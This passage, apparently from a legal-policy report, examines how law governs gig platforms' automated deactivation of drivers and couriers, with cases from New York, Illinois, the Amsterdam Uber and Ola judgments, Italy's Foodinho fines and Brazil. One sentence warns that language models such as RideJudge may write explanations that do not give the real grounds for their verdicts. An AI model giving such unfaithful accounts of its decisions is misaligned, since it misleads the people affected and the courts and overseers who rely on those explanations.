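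In New York, Uber could lock the driver's account on Monday night. The proposed rules would count this as a deactivation only once it had lasted 72 hours, at 9 p.m. on Thursday. Before then, Uber could ask for dashcam footage and decide what to do. If it treated the incident as a first offence, it could send a notice of discipline and let the driver keep working. If it judged the driver an unreasonable risk, it could keep the account locked and send the final notice by the following Tuesday, eight days after the report.

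Uber could also restore access on Thursday and give 14 days' notice of deactivation, but that would be strange. If Uber believes the driver is dangerous, it won't want to allow two more weeks of trips, and otherwise it has little reason to deactivate the account. The notice period seems much more useful for an expired document or a run of poor ratings, which the driver may be able to explain or fix.

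If the driver asked for an informal resolution on the day the final notice arrived, the 15 days would end a little over three weeks after the report. A tribunal or arbitrator could take much longer. Back pay would make the delay less harmful, as it did in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A driver who usually earns $200 a day and wins after 60 working days would recover $12,000.

Short lockouts would count as a deactivation only once they added up to 168 hours within a year, so a driver could be locked out for a total of almost seven days without getting either deactivation notice.

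### Why a judge blocked the New York law

Uber and Lyft sued New York City over its law a day apart in June 2026. Uber argued that the law would shield drivers who behave dangerously and that it violated the company's rights to free speech and due process (Insurance Journal, 2026). U.S. District Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction on 21 July, a week before the law was to take effect. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (Wiessner, 2026) quotes the central finding, which concerns contracts rather than speech.

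The US Constitution restricts laws that impair existing contracts, but courts do not treat the restriction as absolute. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *DoorDash, Inc., et al., v. City of New York* (2023), an earlier decision by Woods in a case brought by food delivery platforms, breaks the test into three parts: substantial impairment, a significant and legitimate public purpose, and reasonable and necessary means. Applied to Local Law 52, the argument goes roughly as follows:

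1. Uber's and Lyft's contracts with drivers give the companies the right to remove people from their apps.
2. The law severely impairs that right by requiring just cause and advance notice.
3. An impairment that severe is allowed only if it advances a broad social or economic interest.
4. The law instead protects a narrow class of drivers, and it interferes with the companies' efforts to keep their platforms safe.
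5. The law is therefore probably unconstitutional.

How severely the law impairs the companies' contracts depends partly on how one reads it. In its proposed rules, published while the lawsuits were under way, the department emphasises that Uber and Lyft keep their own standards of conduct and can lock out a dangerous driver immediately. The city could also argue that ride-hailing in New York is a licensed trade, so the companies had reason to expect new rules when they wrote their contracts.

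The part of the law that covers past deactivations is harder to defend. A driver deactivated between 28 July 2019 and 27 July 2026 could petition to return. The department says this is not retroactive, because a company would owe no back pay for an old deactivation and could put the driver on a waiting list or explain its reasons instead of reinstating the driver. The department would also tell whoever decides the case to consider whether the company had destroyed the records in the ordinary course of business. But Uber could have to defend a removal from 2020 under a just-cause standard, even if its contract allowed the removal at the time.

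The claim that the law protects only a narrow class seems the most doubtful. Uber told Khafagy's publication that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its drivers in the first half of 2025. If each driver faced a 2% risk every six months, about 18% would lose their accounts within five years. The other 82% would also have been protected, just as people who never have a fire still benefit from insurance. Krishnan, the council member who sponsored the bill, said it covers almost 100,000 drivers. One could reply that even 100,000 drivers are a single occupation, and that far more passengers would bear any added risk.

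The department's answer on safety covers how quickly Uber could suspend a driver, but not how hard it could be to prove misconduct afterwards. The exceptions to the notice period would let Uber suspend a driver accused of assault within minutes, but it would later have to prove just cause, perhaps with only one passenger's account. Some guilty drivers would therefore still get back on the app.

Woods's ruling is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's, which addressed speech and vagueness but not contracts. The New York case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the state. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' rights groups asked the court in September to lift the block. If the city loses on the contracts issue, it may be able to try a narrower law. The constitutional clause protects agreements that exist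 when a law passes, so a just-cause rule that applied only to later agreements would be easier to defend.

### The separate law for New York's delivery workers

On the day it first passed the drivers' bill, the council also approved Intro 1332, which covers delivery workers. Adams did not veto it, and it became Local Law 34. According to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026), its main requirements are a stated reason, 120 days' notice before permanent removal, progressive discipline and an independent appeal.

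Streetsblog NYC's *At Last* reports that an earlier version would also have restricted temporary lockouts, but the council dropped that part. Ligia Guallpa of the Workers Justice Project predicted that companies would keep using lockouts as a result. Workers say the apps began blocking access at certain times after the city set a minimum pay rate. Even a courier with strong protection against permanent removal could still lose work to repeated short lockouts.

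Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October 2026, arguing that the law violates their constitutional right to decide who may use their apps. They also object to giving reasons for deactivations. Uber withholds details of fraud findings because couriers could use them to avoid detection, and Instacart says that even "limited detail" can reveal which customer complained.

Instacart's worry is serious for home deliveries. A shopper who made three deliveries on Tuesday and learns that a complaint concerns Tuesday afternoon may well work out the customer's address. The rules proposed for drivers would let a company remove identifying details if it reasonably believed that disclosing them could lead to harm. A similar rule could work for couriers, but it is almost impossible for them to answer "a customer reported you for harassment" without a date or place.

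The companies' figures show how many people the law might help. Instacart says it deactivated about 5% of its 12,000 workers in the past year, or around 600 people. Amazon, which calls deactivations "rare", gives a rate of 2.9% for its 73,400 drivers, or about 2,100 people. Together, the two companies removed about 2,700 people.

A 120-day notice period is also much harder to defend than a 14-day one. Four months is a long time to keep sending orders to someone accused of theft, so the law's fairness to customers depends on when a company may act sooner. Amazon points to Woods's injunction against what it calls a nearly identical law. A different judge would have to decide whether the two laws are that similar, and the city has promised to defend its law.

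### Illinois leaves the terms to bargaining

Only about 3.5% of deactivated drivers in Chicago have regained access, but drivers there may eventually get an appeals process through a union. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act* requires companies to negotiate over deactivations, including notice, procedure and how to resolve claims that a deactivation was unjust. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 7 August 2026, according to WGLT's *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law* (2026).

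A drivers' organisation collects signatures, and the state labour relations board certifies it as the representative of drivers across the state. The organisation then bargains with the largest companies, which together must account for at least 95% of rides. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to arbitration. The terms become binding once the state's Department of Labor approves them.

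Under the act, state supervision is meant to exempt drivers, and the companies that negotiate jointly, from federal and state antitrust law. Drivers who are independent contractors count as separate businesses, so bargaining together over pay could otherwise look like price-fixing.

The act also allows driver organisations to help with deactivation appeals. Seattle's earlier system suggests that such help can make a large difference, but an Illinois driver would depend heavily on the organisation's effort. The act treats poor representation as an unfair practice only if it results from "intentional misconduct", so a driver whose representative forgot to file an appeal might have no claim against the organisation under the act.

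People who have already lost their accounts may also have little influence over who represents them. Every quarter, the companies must list the drivers who completed at least ten rides in the previous six months. The board counts drivers as "active" if they completed at least the median number of rides. A driver whom a company deactivated seven months ago would not be on that company's list, even though that driver may know better than anyone what is wrong with its appeals.

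The act's strongest remedy is for retaliation. A company can't deactivate a driver for filing a complaint or giving evidence under the act. If it does, the board can order it to reinstate the driver and pay the lost earnings, without deducting what the driver earned elsewhere. A driver removed over a mistaken fraud flag has no such protection until a negotiated agreement provides it. The duty to bargain in good faith doesn't require either side to make a concession, so an arbitrator may decide what a company has to prove.

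## Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

In 2020, four former Uber drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber had removed them for "fraudulent activity", which they denied. Their union said that Uber had never shown them its evidence or let them appeal, and that nobody had reported the supposed fraud to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. The European Union had no just-cause law like Seattle's, so the drivers relied on its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

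### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and why, and get a copy of it. For some automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. A driver accused of faking trips could ask for the trip records and, if software made the decision, for an explanation of how it used them.

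Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and have legal effects, or affect them to a similar degree. Lawyers sometimes call it the Kafka provision, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that companies may still make such decisions if the person consents or if a contract makes them necessary. But they must then let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

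Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an employee makes the decision with the help of software. European regulators' guidance requires that employee to have the authority and competence to change the result, so having somebody click "approve" on every verdict isn't enough to avoid Article 22.

Few lawyers expected much from these rules. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the 1995 version as a "dead letter". Until the Amsterdam cases, Gellert and colleagues had expected the new version to be one too.

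### A judgment in Uber's absence

The drivers' first success came in a separate case involving six other drivers, five British and one Dutch. They argued that Uber's software had wrongly accused them of fraud based on mistaken information, as Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports. Uber did not appear in court. The Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had removed the drivers through solely automated decisions and ordered it to compensate them and reinstate them within a week.

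Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a law blog at Leiden University, date the judgment to 24 February 2021, though it became public only in April. Reports also disagree about the penalty for not complying with it. UNLEASH (2021) gives €5,000 a day up to €50,000, while ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* gives a maximum of €150,000.

This was a default judgment, in which a Dutch court grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. Nobody had questioned the drivers' version of events or described Uber's procedure. Uber then decided to contest the judgment, according to International Employment Lawyer. The case showed that drivers could, in principle, use Article 22 to get their accounts back, but it gave little indication of what would happen if Uber defended itself.

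### March 2021: Uber's reviewers and Ola's deductions

Fifteen days after the default judgment, the same court ruled on the four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon, and this time Uber took part. Uber agreed that it used software to look for signs of fraud. But according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber said a specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone.

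The drivers did not dispute this description, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. The court therefore accepted that people had been meaningfully involved, without examining how carefully the two employees worked. This meant that Article 22 did not apply and Uber did not have to explain the software's logic. Uber did have to disclose the data about the alleged fraud on which it had based the deactivations, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers.

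The result was different for Ola. When Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it took money from the driver without human review. The court held that even a financial penalty like this affected drivers significantly, because it reduced what they were owed under their contract. It ordered Ola to disclose the "main assessment criteria" and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believe this was the first time a European court had required a company to explain an automated decision under the GDPR.

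The drivers had also asked about the software Uber used to match drivers with passengers, and the software Ola used to create earning profiles, detect irregularities and allocate trips. The court found that they had not shown that these systems had a significant enough effect.

A driver who lost part of a fare at Ola could learn how the software worked, while a driver who lost their job at Uber could not. A larger loss is a reason for more procedure under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, but once a loss is significant, protection under Article 22 depends on whether a person took part in the decision.

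### What the appeal court expected from a human review

The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments on 4 April 2023, two about Uber and one about Ola. In the deactivation case, the court overturned the earlier finding for three of the four drivers.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said in its defence that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect different kinds of fraud, and that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, made the final decision. Uber said its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

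A protocol shows what employees are supposed to do. The court wanted evidence of what they had done, and did not get:

- an explanation of how the employees' judgement had influenced the decisions about these three drivers;
- any sign that Uber had contacted the three or let them give their side;
- examples or numbers of other cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

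WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also found that Uber had engaged in profiling by using personal data to assess the drivers' reliability and behaviour, and that it had broken Article 22.

The remaining driver lost. Uber had told the driver what conduct led to the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute that Uber had held a personal interview beforehand. The court thought that made real human involvement plausible.

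Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof. If it did, that seems fair, because Uber knows what the two employees in Kraków looked at and could have produced their notes, while a driver in Birmingham has no way of finding out.

Speaking to the driver is an imperfect sign of a real review, because an employee could spend two hours checking GPS traces without phoning anyone, or phone the driver and ignore the answers. But a conversation is easy to prove, and it can reveal facts the software never had, such as a mechanic's mistake on a form.

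Uber could also have shown how often its reviewers disagreed with the software. If they had cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers, for example, the software wasn't deciding alone. Clearing none might have meant that the software was very accurate or that the reviewers were copying its results. Records of how long they spent on each case would help show which explanation was right.

### Fraud prevention and trade secrets

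Uber also argued that explaining its software would reveal trade secrets, which could help competitors and let fraudsters avoid detection. This is a legitimate concern, because a driver who knows that the software flags anyone with 12 paid cancellations a day can stop at 11.

The court nevertheless ruled that Uber could not withhold everything. Dutch law allows a company to withhold information to protect the rights of others only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and Uber had not shown that a complete refusal met that test. In his commentary on the judgments, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation.

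The explanation had to cover the factors in the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", and be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber could apparently comply by telling a driver that the number of paid cancellations counted most and the time between trips counted less, without disclosing the exact limit. The driver could then point out that he works outside a station where passengers often do not show up.

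In the other two judgments, the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about Uber's matching and pricing and about Ola's fraud scores. This went well beyond the 2021 rulings, which had required an explanation only of Ola's deductions.

Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory. The court recognised what amounts to a right to an explanation, but limited it to solely automated decisions. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The GDPR's wording on this point is ambiguous in several languages. He prefers the Austrian reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

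### What the drivers obtained

Uber responded to the appeal judgment mostly with more information about its human review, which the court had already found symbolic. The drivers went back to the District Court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not complied in the cases of two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Uber had again tried to argue that the decisions were not automated.

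Uber owed penalty payments of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000, and the judge refused to cap them. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, she thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business model.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver. Uber had told him that an automated rule compared the number of cancelled rides for which he received a fee with the number of rides he completed. The rule flagged him because he had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time. The explanation is fairly short, but the driver can check the numbers against his own records and offer an innocent reason for them.

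Uber owed the two drivers penalty payments because it had failed to explain its decisions, not as compensation for losing their work. It could have avoided the payments by promptly sending a good explanation, or stopped them later by sending one, even if the accusations of fraud were false.

Published summaries of the 2023 judgments describe orders to disclose information, but mention no order to reinstate the drivers or pay their lost earnings, and no finding on whether the drivers had committed fraud. About three years after filing the case, the drivers had established that Uber should not have made its decisions in this way, but apparently not that the decisions were wrong.

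### The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine

The drivers in these cases had to bring the claims themselves, but a data protection authority can investigate a whole system. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. That case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its headquarters in Amsterdam.

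CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, lists the decisions that counted as solely automated: temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made them.

Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people the system affected in total.

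The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, and courts have reduced or annulled many large fines under the GDPR. Even if the fine is upheld, the money won't go to the drivers. A Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

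The ruling matters for urgent safety cases because it treats even a temporary block as a significant decision. If a passenger reports an assault at midnight and software locks the driver's account, the platform needs a legal exception and the safeguards that go with it. It would be simpler to have an employee on duty read the report within minutes and decide whether to suspend the driver, which would hardly delay protecting passengers.

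### The EU Court of Justice on scores and explanations

The Amsterdam appeal court ruled without guidance from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, on how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as solely automated. The Court of Justice gave some guidance in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score could itself be a solely automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

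A fraud score could count as a decision in the same way if a platform's reviewers nearly always follow it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly concludes that a company can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight of certain systems, and warn its staff about trusting software too readily, but still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

It is less certain how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to Uber. The court was worried that a bank might not know how an outside agency calculated a score, while the agency could refuse to explain because it had not made the loan decision. Uber drivers don't face that division, since Uber both runs the software and employs the reviewers. But the underlying concern, that a formal human decision could deprive people of protection, applies to both.

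The second important case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a person who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the person had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this does not mean handing over the algorithm or a formula the person can't use. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), it must also let the person check that the decision was accurate and see a causal link between the method and the result.

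The words "actually applied" could be a problem for platforms that use language models like RideJudge, because the models' written explanations may not give the real grounds for a verdict. A platform would probably have to test those explanations before relying on them in court.

The ruling also sets out a clearer procedure for trade secrets than the Amsterdam court did. A company that wants to keep information confidential must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. New York's proposed rule would similarly require companies to show redacted material to an outsider on request. The ruling's procedure is much better for drivers than letting companies judge their own secrecy claims, though a dispute over a few lines of explanation could still take years.

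*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an older argument by Edwards and Veale that an explanation is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. A driver who is accurately told that a high cancellation ratio led to his removal can use that information only if somebody at Uber will listen and has the power to restore his account.

### Possible changes in the EU and new rules in Britain

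The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new article would replace an individual right with the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The proposal also states that a company may rely on software alone even if a human could have made the decision.

The proposal would help a platform that claims the exception for contracts. Under the present text, a driver can argue that automatic suspension isn't "necessary" for the contract, because Uber could have paid someone to check. The proposal would make that argument much weaker. In PPC Land's view, the analysis behind the 2026 fine would have been different if the new text had applied.

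The Dutch authority has been working on stricter guidance. In a March 2025 draft, it said that reviewers must have real power to overrule software and must use that power when warranted. In April 2026 the authority opened a consultation on what an explanation should contain and how far trade secrets can limit it.

Britain, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked, has already changed the version of the GDPR it kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant, solely automated decisions, which were generally banned before, as long as there are safeguards. A company must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, and these may cover some face checks because the law treats biometric data used to identify a person as sensitive.

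The British act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and lets the government specify what counts as meaningful. A broad definition could undo much of what the Amsterdam appeal court required of Uber. For example, if ministers decided that an employee's approval was enough, a platform would not need to show that anyone had spoken to the driver.

Losing the EU ban on automated decisions may matter less than it seems for a British driver whom software removes by mistake. The ban has exceptions, and the new safeguards would require platforms to offer an appeal, which the four drivers said they never had. But the safeguards apply after the decision, so the driver may have no income while waiting for a human to review it.

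British drivers may still be able to use EU law. In 2026 a foundation connected with data rights for workers brought a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries, including the UK. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, argues that the GDPR covers them because Uber's Dutch company handles their data. The action concerns pay and the allocation of rides rather than deactivation. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that about two-thirds of the British drivers in their data lost an average of £5,337 a year through Uber's automated system. The court would have to decide whether these claims are right, and whether setting a fare or offering a ride affects a driver enough for Article 22 to apply.

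### When a real reviewer confirms a wrong verdict

In the fourth driver's case, the appeal court found that the decision was not solely automated because Uber had interviewed the driver. The driver therefore had no right to learn how the fraud software worked. But an interviewer who trusts the software may ask only about the suspicious trips and treat an honest but confused answer as a sign of guilt.

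Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, 800 guilty and 200 innocent. The platform can deactivate them all automatically, have employees check the same trip records, or have employees check the records and interview each driver. Assume a court would accept either check as meaningful.

| | Software alone | Employees check the records | Employees also interview drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent drivers cleared | 0 | 20 | 120 |
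| Innocent drivers deactivated | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Guilty drivers cleared | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Precision | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Innocent drivers deactivated who can rely on Article 22 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Interviews help a great deal in this example, though they also let some guilty drivers return because they are persuasive. Checking the records achieves very little, because the employees see the same misleading data that the software used. Yet this check removes Article 22 protection from all 180 innocent drivers who still lose their accounts. A platform that wants to avoid explaining its software therefore has a reason to pay for some review, even if the review corrects few mistakes.

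The Amsterdam judgment reduces this problem by requiring evidence that reviewers do more than approve the software's decision. It can't eliminate the problem, because a court can judge whether a review was meaningful without deciding whether the reviewer was right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies on solely automated decisions, 12 of which include a right to human intervention, and argues more broadly that people are often unable to provide the oversight such policies expect.

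Drivers whose cases get real human review still have some rights under the GDPR. They can ask for a copy of their personal data, as the four drivers successfully did in March 2021, and ask the company to correct inaccuracies. If the GPS trace shows a car on the wrong street, the driver may be able to prove it. These rights are less useful when the data is accurate but the software's conclusion is wrong, such as when it treats two phones as two drivers.

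The Austrian reading that Metikoš favours would at least extend the right to an explanation to these cases. Companies could object that they would have to explain thousands of ordinary office decisions, since nearly every modern decision involves some software. Limiting the duty to decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a deactivation, would answer most of that objection. The AI Act moves in this direction by granting a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, even when a human makes them. But *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) finds that the act leaves many legal questions open, and a simple set of fraud rules written by people might not count as AI.

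The EU's newer directive on platform work requires a human to make decisions such as deactivation, even if software contributed to them. This rules out automatic removal, but the human could still wrongly remove an innocent driver. To prevent that, somebody outside the company would have to look at the trips, hear the driver's explanation and decide whether there was any fraud.

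## Glovo in Italy and 99 in Brazil

In July 2019, officials from Italy's data protection authority spent two days at Foodinho, which runs the Spanish delivery app Glovo in Italy. They logged in to its systems, read riders' scores and watched riders move across a live map, but did not retry any worker's case. The authority fined Foodinho in 2021, inspected it again and imposed a larger fine in 2024. In Brazil, a driver lost access to the app of 99, a ride-hailing company that DiDi owns, and took the company to one of the country's highest courts.

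### How Foodinho scored its riders

Glovo riders in Italy book their shifts in advance, and a higher score lets them choose earlier. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the authority's first decision, gives the score's weights from 2019. Working at busy times and "efficiency", which included accepting an order within 30 seconds and checking in on time, counted for 35% each. Customers' feedback made up 15%, completed orders 10% and restaurants' feedback 5%.

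Only negative feedback changed the score. Each bad report from a restaurant in the last 50 orders apparently took a fifth off the part of the score based on restaurant feedback, so five would reduce that part to zero even if the restaurants were satisfied with the other 45 orders.

Foodinho said riders could object by chat, by email or at a help desk. The authority found no evidence that the company had set up these channels for challenging automated decisions, or that riders knew they could challenge one. Foodinho also did not regularly check whether its algorithms gave accurate results. The authority accepted that Foodinho needed automated decisions to carry out its contracts with riders, which Article 22 of the GDPR permits, but the company still owed riders human intervention and a way to contest the result.

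By 2023 the formula had changed, and customer ratings now counted for 33% of the score in Florence. The software also stretched small differences between riders. If ratings in a city ran from 4 to 5, it rescaled them to run from 0 to 5, so a rider rated 4.2 would get 1 and a rider rated 4.8 would get 4. With the 33% weight, that 0.6-point gap became almost a full point on the five-point overall score, which the software then stretched again. Riders could see their thumbs up and thumbs down but not which orders they came from, so they could make only a general complaint, and it was hard to explain, for example, that a restaurant had been late.

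### The message to Sebastian Galassi

Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, while delivering for Glovo. Two days later, his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family made the message public, and the authority opened a second investigation.

In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority reconstructed what had happened:

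1. On the evening of 2 October, Foodinho managers received a news agency report that a Glovo rider had died.
2. At 9:01 the next morning, a manager told an employee to disable the account and "do as for the others".
3. The employee disabled it by hand, so that nobody else could use it, and chose "other" because the list of reasons had no entry for a death.
4. The system, which sent a standard message whenever an account's status changed, sent the accusation.

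An employee, not software, closed Galassi's account, and did so for a sensible reason rather than because Galassi had failed to finish his delivery. The software then sent a text that gave a false reason. Foodinho called this human error, but the authority disagreed, because the system would have sent the same text whatever reason the employee had chosen. The manager's words also suggest that Foodinho had handled similar cases this way before.

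Living riders got the same message, in addition to the email about their particular problem. A rider who only had to renew a document would get one email explaining what to do and another message saying that the account was closed for breaking the rules, with no mention that the rider could get it back. Some riders may well have given up, and no count of appeals would include them.

Foodinho argued that data protection law did not cover the message because Galassi was dead. The authority replied that Italian law protects dead people's data in some circumstances, and that its investigation concerned every rider. By February 2024 the company had drafted separate messages for accidents and other changes of status. It had still not started using them when the authority issued its decision that November, and the drafts existed only in English.

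### Automatic blocks and human deactivations

Foodinho recorded 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocks in 2022, when it had 36,545 active riders. Blocks outnumbered riders, presumably because the software blocked some people repeatedly.

The software automatically blocked a rider's account when, for example, a document expired, the rider had not completed compulsory training, or the rider was holding too much of the customers' cash. These are mostly simple facts that software is suited to checking. But an employee had to approve the rider's documents before the account reopened, so the penalty started instantly and its length depended on how soon an employee acted.

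Before deactivating a rider, Foodinho emailed them an accusation, such as fraud, and suspended their account. The rider had six days to answer. If they didn't, Foodinho ended the relationship with a second email. If they did, the operations team decided whether to accept the answer. This is better than what the four Uber drivers in Amsterdam described, since the rider at least got an accusation and a chance to reply. Foodinho said that employees made the final decisions and submitted an expert report to prove it.

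The authority found serious faults in the report. Its authors argued that there were few enough deactivations for people to have handled, but their count of 3,768 covered only March to late December 2022. The full-year total gives a daily average nearly 40% higher, and the same staff also had to deal with the blocks. Worse, the authors had searched only for records that contained an operator's email address, so they could not have found any account that the system had deactivated by itself.

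The authority saw no real room for human judgement in several kinds of deactivation. For example, Foodinho treated two shift bookings within a second as proof that a rider was using a bot. That inference is probably right in most cases, but an employee who sees only the two timestamps can do little but accept it.

Some of the people involved worked for outside call centres. Foodinho had said that these firms only helped riders join and gave them live support, but its records showed that their staff also deactivated riders. The authority found no evidence that Foodinho had given them instructions for this before 2024, so the staff handling these cases may never have learned what would justify clearing a rider.

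### Errors the company had not noticed

Inspectors also found that Foodinho's system had given every Italian rider a "rating" of 4.5 since 2021. Foodinho said the rating was left over from an earlier version of the app and no longer used, and it learned what the number was only during the inspection. It removed the number in January 2024. Since every rider had the same rating, the mistake probably didn't deprive anyone of work. It is more worrying that Foodinho did not know what its system was recording about riders.

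The company's face checks could do more harm. A bug sometimes closed the app mid-check, and the system recorded this as a failed attempt, which could lead to an unjustified block. Foodinho stopped the checks in July 2022 and gradually brought them back from February 2023. The authority banned them because no Italian law allowed this use of workers' biometric data. It added that a rider could pass the check and then hand the phone to somebody else. The ban removes one source of false accusations, but Foodinho still has a legitimate interest in knowing who makes its deliveries and will need another way to find out.

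Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders, or give them less work, for refusing orders. Foodinho told the authority that it never deactivated anyone for this, and that "many reassignments" and "bad rating" were only unused options in Glovo's international software. But in the company's own records, operators had given reassignments (orders a rider refused or gave up) as a reason for disconnecting riders. Foodinho removed both options in February 2024.

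### Two fines and a list of orders

The 2021 fine was €2.6 million and the 2024 fine was €5 million, and none of the money went to the riders. The fines come to about €139 and €137 per affected rider, so the second was no heavier by that measure.

The orders could matter more to them. Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) described the first decision as an order to change the algorithms, but the authority left most of the design to Foodinho. It gave the company 60 days to provide human intervention and a way to contest decisions, and a further period to check its scoring for errors and for abuse of customer feedback. The 2024 decision repeated these orders and made some of them more specific. Foodinho had to train the staff who review decisions and let them ignore the software's output. It also had to rewrite the deactivation messages within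 60 days and delete the face data within 30.

It is a poor sign that the authority had to repeat itself, and it gave Foodinho's failure to make significant changes as a reason for a higher fine. But the company had challenged the first decision, and a court in Milan annulled it in April 2022. Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the 2021 decision became final. The company is partly excused because all the inspections for the second decision took place during the 17 months when the first was annulled.

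Italian labour courts reached similar conclusions in cases against Foodinho. In 2023 a court in Palermo found that the company had not proved the human involvement it claimed, and that any involvement would have come when people entered data or started the system, not at the final decision. In a separate judgment that November, the Palermo court held that three parts of the score were discriminatory: the number of deliveries, work at busy times and missed shifts. It also ordered a plan to remove their effects. In March 2024 a Turin court ruled that the scoring system was fully automated.

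### Brazil's Superior Court of Justice

The Superior Court of Justice is Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law that don't involve the constitution. On 18 June 2024 one of its panels ruled on the driver's claim against 99, in an opinion by Justice Nancy Andrighi.

The court treated the information behind the driver's removal as personal data, so Brazil's data protection law applied. That law requires transparency, so a platform must tell drivers why it has suspended them. Article 20 also lets people request a review of decisions that software alone has made about them, including decisions that define their professional profile. The court concluded that a suspended driver has a right to reasons, a review and a defence.

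The driver still lost. The court held that a platform may suspend a driver immediately if the alleged conduct is serious enough, and hear the driver's defence afterwards. If the platform considers that defence and concludes that the violation happened, it may make the removal permanent.

Article 20 does not require a person to carry out the review, because Brazil's president vetoed that requirement in 2019. A platform could therefore argue that running the case through a second program is enough, though it is hard to see how a program would consider a driver's defence in the way the court described. The article also lets a company withhold trade secrets when it explains its criteria, but if it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

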